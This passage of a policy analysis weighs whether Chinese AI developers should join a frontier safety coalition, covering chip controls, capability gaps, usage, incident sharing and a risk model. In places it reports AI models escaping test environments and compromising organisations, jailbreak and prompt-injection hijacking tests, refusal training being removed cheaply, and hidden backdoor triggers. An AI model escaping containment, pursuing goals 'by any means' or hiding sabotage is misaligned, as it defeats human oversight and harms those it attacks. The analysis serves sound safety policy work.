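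These positions are compatible if the controls preserve an American lead. American developers could then slow down with less fear that China would overtake them, and the US government would have more time to negotiate. But the controls would also make a slowdown less attractive to China, which would have to accept limits while remaining behind. Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests at the September summit.

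Amodei proposed a more modest starting point to the UN Security Council on 23 September. Countries would first agree on limits they could all accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then develop ways to check each other's compliance, and later a global alert system. A country can want protection from biological weapons whether it is ahead or behind in AI, so chip controls are a smaller obstacle to this first step than to a general slowdown. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Council for fast, shared incident reporting. Both men's companies also have a commercial interest in the outcome because, as Roytburg points out, the testing requirements they favour would be easiest for a few well-funded companies to meet.

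Beijing called the essay containment. The foreign ministry accused its author of "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Some Chinese commentators argued that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). But Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing that the two countries should build up their AI dialogue. Beijing objects mainly to being held back, so it is much more hostile to chip controls than to talks.

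### Security risk or useful insight

Members of Congress from both parties have objected to technical ties with China. The House Select Committee on China objected over NASA grants, and Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, objected over RISC-V. Their reasoning would also apply to a safety coalition, though neither was discussing one. RAND's warning that much safety research also makes models more capable strengthens that reasoning. It applies far less to a bare incident alert, which contains little that a rival could build on.

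Some former US officials see the same rivalry as a reason to talk. Jeannette Chu, once the senior export-control officer at the US embassy in Beijing, argued that talks are how Americans learn where Chinese AI is going and where it has failed. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that she also mentioned understanding Chinese vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. This gives Washington a good reason to attend a dialogue, but it is a poor basis for a coalition, because neither side would report its own accidents candidly if each came mainly to discover the other's weaknesses.

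Several specialists favour modest technical exchanges. At a Brookings event in October, Kyle Chan, a fellow there, proposed "selective sharing", starting with limited information about incidents, some of it already public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested comparing ways to build secure test environments and to test models that may behave differently when they detect an evaluation. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a template because the United States and China see the risks differently and lack the necessary data. He considered standards and guidelines more realistic, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

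### What is politically infeasible

An activity is politically infeasible if a government whose consent it needs would very probably refuse for about the next two years, even if the law allowed it. Ham and colleagues suspected that Japanese membership of SEMATECH's 1998 programme was infeasible in this sense, yet SEMATECH had earlier invited the same companies to help test wafer equipment. Because the answer can differ by activity, the four possibilities for AI also need separate answers.

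A hotline is feasible because both governments have publicly agreed to one and it doesn't require either to reveal how its models work. Its usefulness is much less certain. There would be more reason for confidence if the governments named contacts, defined a reportable incident or successfully sent a test message. If another AI agent broke into networks across the Pacific and neither government used the hotline, or if either suspended it during a dispute about trade or Taiwan, that would be strong evidence that the agreement was mostly for show.

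**Shared test methods** are feasible if members intend to publish them. American export rules exempt most of this work, China's draft rules would simplify transfers for international standards, and Bessent put testing on his agenda. Private question banks and tests of hacking ability are doubtful, because either government could see them as help for a rival. The best evidence that shared methods are feasible would be one that American and Chinese developers wrote together and both used. Even published work would become harder if Washington adopted Warner's suggestion of stricter rules where listed companies help govern a standards body.

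**Joint testing** of published models is already possible, because American and Chinese teams can each test the same model on their own computers and compare results. Joint testing of unreleased, closed models is infeasible for now. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their models in China, and US agencies have told developers to alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers. Anthropic reportedly refused to give even Britain's safety institute its latest model before release. Chinese officials also have reasons to refuse joint testing, and they now limit foreign travel by AI researchers.

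A trial in a third country could change this judgement, especially if both governments approved the list of tests beforehand and the host kept the model's weights. A reliable way to distinguish safety testing from distillation would also help. An agreement to test only published models would be useful, but it would not show that either side was ready to open an unreleased model to testing.

Full membership of a body like the Frontier Model Forum is infeasible for Chinese developers at present. Members exchange warnings about people who try to misuse or copy their models, and American agencies accuse several leading Chinese developers of doing so. Even without a ban, the threat of a congressional inquiry or the loss of government business could deter American companies. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) mentions Republican losses in the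 November midterm elections, but these are unlikely to change the situation because both parties criticize Chinese participation.

Ant Group's entry to the Agentic AI Foundation shows that a Chinese developer can join a body that only publishes standards or collects common promises. A Chinese developer could probably join a safety coalition of that kind too, if Beijing did not object.

The most convincing evidence that prospects for a confidential exchange had improved would be written approval from the Commerce Department for a named Chinese developer to receive a defined class of safety information. It would also be evidence of improvement if both governments gave companies seats in the official dialogue, particularly if the companies could then contact each other directly. Adding DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot to the Entity List would worsen those prospects and put at risk some of the exchanges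 of test methods that are feasible now.

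## What is lost when Chinese developers stay outside

In government tests in 2026, leading Chinese AI models were only about four to eight months behind comparable American ones, and American companies already rely on some of them. A safety coalition that leaves out Chinese developers therefore loses more than it would if their models were weak or little used.

### How far behind Chinese models are

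The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* in 2026. CAISI combines a model's results on many tests into one score, and each extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. Digital Today reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 200 points more than Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If that test used the same scale, DeepSeek's model would solve about three-quarters of the tasks on which Kimi K2.5 had an even chance.

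Testers can also express a gap in months, by finding an older American model with similar results and comparing release dates. Britain's AI Security Institute did this for hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and then had them attack simulated computer networks. One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table combines the British results with the American ones, including the eight-month figure in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

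| Chinese model | Test | American model with similar results | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | US, nine benchmarks in five areas | GPT-5 (August 2025) | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | British, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | US, overall ability | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | US, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 4 months |
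| GLM-5.2 | British, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | British, simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months in hacking, so the lead has shrunk. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence than the short-task results because it used fewer network tests.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of the network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so this is evidence that the model could break into a small, poorly protected company, but not evidence that it could break into a well-guarded one. On a separate test with 41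 known flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. According to the House Homeland Security Committee and China Select Committee (2026), an American AI developer reported the next month that the model could build complete hacking tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release in April because of its hacking ability. The developer competes with Z.ai and had an interest in raising the alarm, but NIST also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far.

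### How widely people use them

The committees' Republican chairs published their report on 20 November 2026 after a seven-month investigation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the chairs reported that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads from the leading open-model site over the previous year. The best American open-weight model ranked tenth in a recent independent comparison, behind six Chinese ones.

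The chairs examined three companies. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers, and one of these models handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The coding company behind Cursor built its main model on one of Moonshot's. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) adds that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, so spending figures are a poor measure of how many companies use these models.

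The three cases show that ordinary American businesses use Chinese models in daily work, though three companies are not a representative sample. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one copy can serve millions of customers and a developer may download a model and never run it. Price is part of the reason businesses use Chinese models. An attempt at the British network attack cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

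Many of the models in use are also altered copies. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on the sharing site Hugging Face. Neither a government nor a coalition that included Alibaba could test them all, and a good result for the original would not prove that a modified copy is safe. But the coalition could find problems in the original before anyone copied it.

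### Safety practices that do not reach capable models

The most direct loss is that a coalition's best safety practices may not reach developers whose models are nearly as capable as its members'. Government tests found gaps that such practices might fill. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 plainly malicious hacking requests that CAISI sent it, even when testers used the most effective of 30 known jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten practical tasks in building hacking tools with no openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models.

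GLM-5.2 also did well in a test of hijacking, in which an attacker takes over an AI agent by hiding instructions in something it reads, such as an email. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded against it. GLM-5.2 was harder to hijack than other Chinese open-weight models, but it was easier to hijack than the American models when testers developed new attacks.

These comparisons partly reflect how developers release their models. The American models ran with their companies' filters switched on, while the centre tested GLM-5.2 on its own servers without any filters Z.ai might use in its online service. Anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 gets it in much the same state.

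This limits what Z.ai could gain from a coalition. A company that runs its own model can monitor requests, block dangerous ones and ban users. As AISI points out, it can't do this with copies that other people run. Training a model to refuse doesn't solve the problem, because users can train the refusals away. According to Bot Mutiny, the House chairs report that GLM-5.3 at first refused about 95 percent of requests in a test, and that an estimated $4,400 of work reduced this to between 3 and 6 percent.

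For open-weight models, the most useful practices to share concern what a developer teaches a model and whether it publishes the weights. Z.ai has already adopted one such practice by delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security companies took part in the testing. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before using their strongest hacking models, with no end date for the requirement.

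Z.ai adopted the delay without belonging to the Frontier Model Forum, so outsiders can improve on their own. But defenders may need months rather than two weeks. If Z.ai had been a member, others in the Forum might have persuaded it to wait longer, or at least have learned earlier what its testers found.

### Missing incident reports

After OpenAI's models broke out of their training environment in July 2026, Anthropic found that its own models had compromised three other organisations that month. According to the German Marshall Fund, Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3 later went beyond the limits of safety tests. American and Chinese companies were dealing with the same kind of failure within weeks of each other, when exchanging incident reports would be most useful.

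Kimi K3's escape also shows why Moonshot's membership would not be enough. The model reached the open internet during a test by someone outside the company. A researcher quoted in Khanna's (2026) letter to the Commerce Secretary described the model as "very good at following a goal by any means necessary". Moonshot could not have reported the escape until someone told the company about it. To learn of accidents with open-weight models, a coalition would therefore need reports from testers and from the companies that run the models, as well as from developers.

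Only Moonshot could report what happened during its own training and internal tests. Outsiders cannot say how many accidents Chinese developers have had at those stages. Three of the four companies that the German Marshall Fund names are American, but American companies may simply have disclosed more or had more people watching them. The planned channel between the two governments might carry news of a major accident, but probably not of the small failures that could help another developer avoid a large one.

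### Lost safety research

Joint academic research has survived the rivalry between the United States and China better than cooperation between companies. Bucknall and colleagues found that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the country whose researchers most often write AI safety papers with Americans, and that it has kept that position since, although their data leave out 2023 and 2024, which were incomplete. Most American safety papers have no foreign authors, so joint work with China is a small part of the total.

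Developers can use published research from other countries without joining a coalition with them. In 2015 a team at Microsoft Research Asia, Microsoft's institute in China, introduced deep residual networks, which made it practical to train much deeper models. Developers everywhere could use the design, just as researchers everywhere can study China's open-weight models.

A coalition without Chinese developers would mainly lose their unpublished work, especially failed experiments. Researchers seldom write papers about a safety method that didn't work, so an American company may spend months on an idea that Alibaba has already abandoned. SEMATECH seems to have spared its members some of this waste. No one has measured how much unpublished safety research Chinese companies have, and if they have little, this loss is small.

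### Fear of being overtaken

Any rule that slows members down is harder to accept if outsiders keep going. Trump has argued that stronger regulation could let China overtake the United States in AI, ABC News reports. The test results give his concern some basis, since all or nearly all of a four-to-seven-month lead in hacking would disappear if members paused for six months while Chinese developers kept their pace.

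But Chinese developers might not keep up their pace. The House chairs found that much of their apparent progress rests on abilities taken from American models. If that is right, an American pause would also leave them with less to copy. They could still improve their models in other ways, but probably more slowly. People who believe that China depends heavily on distillation therefore have less reason to fear a pause.

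Membership would reduce this fear only if Chinese developers also promised to slow down and the other members could check that they did. A coalition that only exchanged test methods would give American companies no assurance about what DeepSeek was training. The loss is therefore important for a coalition that wants to limit development and fairly small for one that shares research.

### An invented example

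Suppose that a coalition's members together have a 1 percent chance each year of causing a serious accident, while developers outside it have a 4 percent chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one accident is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p_m)(1 - p_o)$$

where $p_m$ is the members' risk and $p_o$ the outsiders'. With these figures, $P = 1 - 0.99 \times 0.96$, or 4.96 percent.

| What changes | Members' risk | Outsiders' risk | Chance of at least one accident |
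|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 4% | 4.96% |
| Members halve their risk | 0.5% | 4% | 4.48% |
| Members eliminate their risk | 0% | 4% | 4.00% |
| Outsiders join and halve their risk | 1% | 2% | 2.98% |
| They also speed up, which multiplies their risk by 1.5 | 1% | 3% | 3.97% |
| They speed up enough to double their risk again | 1% | 4% | 4.96% |

Halving the outsiders' risk reduces the total by almost two percentage points, four times as much as halving the members'. Even perfect safety among the members would leave a 4 percent risk. But joining the coalition may also give the outsiders knowledge that helps them build powerful models sooner, with less time to make them safe. If that doubles their risk, it cancels the benefit of halving it. More generally, if better safety methods multiply the outsiders' risk by $s$ and faster development multiplies it by $k$, admitting them lowers the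 chance of an accident only if $s \times k$ is less than 1.

The result depends on the assumption that outsiders are four times as dangerous as members. If members had the 4 percent risk and outsiders the 1 percent, halving the outsiders' risk would lower the total only to 4.48 percent. Members could be the more dangerous group, because they build the most capable models and have had serious incidents of their own. The tests of Chinese models found weaker safeguards in some areas, but nobody has used such results to estimate the yearly chance of an accident.

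The risks may not be independent either. Two developers that rely on the same faulty method could fail together, and a distilled model may inherit the original's weaknesses. The example also treats all accidents as equally harmful, though a more powerful model could do far more damage.

The example's most important omission is misuse. The House Homeland Security Committee and China Select Committee describe break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn of 2026. Public reports say the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The model did what its user wanted, so this was not the kind of accident in the example. Better training at DeepSeek might have made the attack harder, but an attacker with the weights could have removed the safeguards.

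The example also leaves out military advantage. An American official might reject a change that cut the risk of accidents from 4.96 to 2.98 percent if it also brought China's armed forces six months closer to a better cyberweapon. A Chinese official could reason the same way about American forces. Any estimate of how many percentage points of safety are worth a month's lead would be a political judgement.

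### The case for keeping them out

If American companies reach a new level of hacking ability first, they can give selected defenders access to their models, and those defenders can repair software before a similar model becomes available to everyone. AISI calls this a window for preparation. If shared knowledge cut a four-month window in half, defenders would have only two months to repair the software used by power networks and banks. Users of the published model would cause the harm, even if its Chinese developer had behaved responsibly.

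Safety work can shorten the window in ways that are hard to avoid. To find the most dangerous thing a model can do, testers must get its best performance, so they look for techniques that improve it. For example, researchers found that telling models to "think step by step" made them much better at many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their products. An American company that shared its hacking tests, including such techniques, with a Chinese company might therefore give it a quick way to make its model better at hacking.

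Promises would be hard to check because the technology for verifying how much computing power a developer has used is at an early stage. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that a partner who helps design a checking system might hide a flaw in it and use that flaw to fake compliance. If a Chinese member secretly broke a promise, honest members would have slowed down for nothing and might be worse off than if they had never admitted that member.

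A smaller group may also agree on stricter rules. Companies under the same government can enforce a contract in its courts, and they don't have to weaken a rule to avoid a foreign state's veto. Six American companies could in principle agree to let outside inspectors delay their releases, but both governments would have to accept this arrangement before Chinese companies could do the same.

Exclusion can also serve as a penalty. If the six companies that American agencies accuse of distillation could join on equal terms, they would have less reason to stop.

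These arguments for exclusion are strongest for hacking tests, unpublished techniques and binding limits on development. They give little reason to refuse a common format for incident reports. The gap in hacking also narrowed while Chinese developers were outside the Forum. It might have narrowed faster with them inside, but members cannot rely on exclusion to preserve their lead.

The advantage of stricter rules is also limited. In the invented example, even the strictest rules for members still leave the outsiders' 4 percent. If those rules delay members' models or make them more expensive, some customers may switch to the outsiders' models, which would undo part of the benefit.

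### Which topics are safer to share

Bucknall and colleagues assessed four broad areas of cooperation and found large differences between topics within them. The table groups some of these topics by how much a rival might learn.

| Topic | What a rival might gain | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of an AI incident and rules for reporting one | Little, if members work from common knowledge | Agree in advance who receives which details |
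| Safety frameworks and risk thresholds | Little | Describe the result a developer must achieve, not its methods |
| Tests for false or biased answers | Little | Avoid subjects linked to national security |
| General software for running tests | Little | Leave out the sensitive test questions |
| Ways to protect model weights from theft | Weaknesses in members' current security | Share only general standards |
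| Ways to verify computing use | Details of chips and data centres, or a chance to plant a flaw | Develop the system publicly and pay people to find faults |
| Shared research computers | Computing power for other projects, or a chance to tamper with the system | Build monitoring into the computers |
| Hacking and weapons tests, and techniques for getting the best performance from a model | Direct help in building more dangerous models | Keep the work separate, or use a secure testing system that hides the questions |

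The first four topics would suit a coalition that included Chinese developers from the start. Members could define an incident without revealing anything about their models, and each could then apply the definition at home. Even this work has risks, because governments and companies sometimes use standards bodies to promote their own technology, and political pressure could weaken the science behind a safety rule.

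A member that used the shared computers to build a dangerous model would be easier to detect than one doing so in its own data centre. However, it would be using equipment that the other members had helped to pay for.

The paper ranks topics by risk and leaves their benefits for later research. A coalition also needs to know which topics prevent the most harm, and the safest may not be the most useful. A common definition of an incident doesn't prevent harm until developers use it to report incidents. Testing models for hacking ability carries much more risk, but it might reveal a dangerous ability before a developer publishes a model that can't be withdrawn.

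### What a coalition can recover without Chinese members

**Published methods** can spread some safety practices. SEMATECH's non-members apparently gained from its technical announcements, and a safety coalition has more reason than SEMATECH did to want outsiders to benefit. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, it gave no results of its own on the model's hacking ability or safeguards. CAISI tested the model with ExploitBench, a public test of hacking ability from Carnegie Mellon University, and published the results in July. In August, Z.ai published GLM-5.3's score on the same test.

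Z.ai may have used the test for its own reasons, since a high hacking score attracts security companies as customers, but American researchers had written the test and anyone could repeat it. Members could publish more such tests, along with advice on when a score should delay a release. Moonshot and OpenAI can both read NIST's guidance on preparing for incidents when training and testing advanced models.

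Publication is a poor way to share anything attackers could use, including new jailbreaks and the details of an escape. It also gives members nothing in return. If Z.ai discovered that a published method failed, it would have no duty to tell the members.

Testing a Chinese developer's downloadable models reveals part of what members would learn from the developer itself. American and British officials have tested models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot without those companies joining a consortium. A coalition could pay for more of this testing and publish the results in Chinese as well as English, so that the developers and their customers could use them.

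The main weakness of testing by outsiders is timing. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated three weeks after the model's release, by which time anyone could have downloaded it. The joint test of Kimi K3 was quicker. Moonshot had opened the model to users before publishing its weights, and the two institutes reported four days before the weights were due. They found that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. The institutes could warn the public, but as outsiders they had no agreed way to ask Moonshot for a delay.

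Tests can also miss deliberate flaws. War on the Rocks explains that a hidden flaw may be triggered only by a very specific input, so a model can pass standard safety tests and still be open to sabotage. Membership would not reliably fix this, because a developer that planted a flaw would be unlikely to tell the coalition. But access to training data and staff would give honest members more places to look for accidental flaws.

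A coalition also cannot assume that government testing will continue unchanged. Khanna, the leading Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, complained in August that the American centre had lost two leaders since April and had stopped publishing results on Chinese censorship and propaganda. He had a political interest in criticising the administration, and the centre has since published an assessment of GLM-5.3, so it did not stop testing Chinese models. Independent testers would still make the coalition less dependent on one agency.

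All outside testing would become harder if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, because testers could not repeat a test on an unchanged copy.

Rules for market access could give Chinese developers a reason to make their models safer. If large customers required a safety test before using any model, wherever its developer was based, developers would know what they had to fix to win that business. The House chairs instead recommend barring Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow exceptions, and from high-risk uses in critical infrastructure. This might protect those systems, but a Chinese developer could not win the business back by making a safer model.

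The chairs also want a standard for recording where a model came from, and a list of the AI components inside each product. Both would help with safety even without a ban. If testers found a serious flaw in Qwen, a company could check whether its chatbot contained a modified version. Early warning would matter because some models take time to replace. DoorDash said it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately but would need up to six months for one that was part of a larger system.

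Customers have little influence over developers they do not pay. If Airbnb stopped using Qwen, Alibaba would lose a well-known user but no licence fee. That may change, because some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, in which they can ask for incident reports and advance notice of safety problems.
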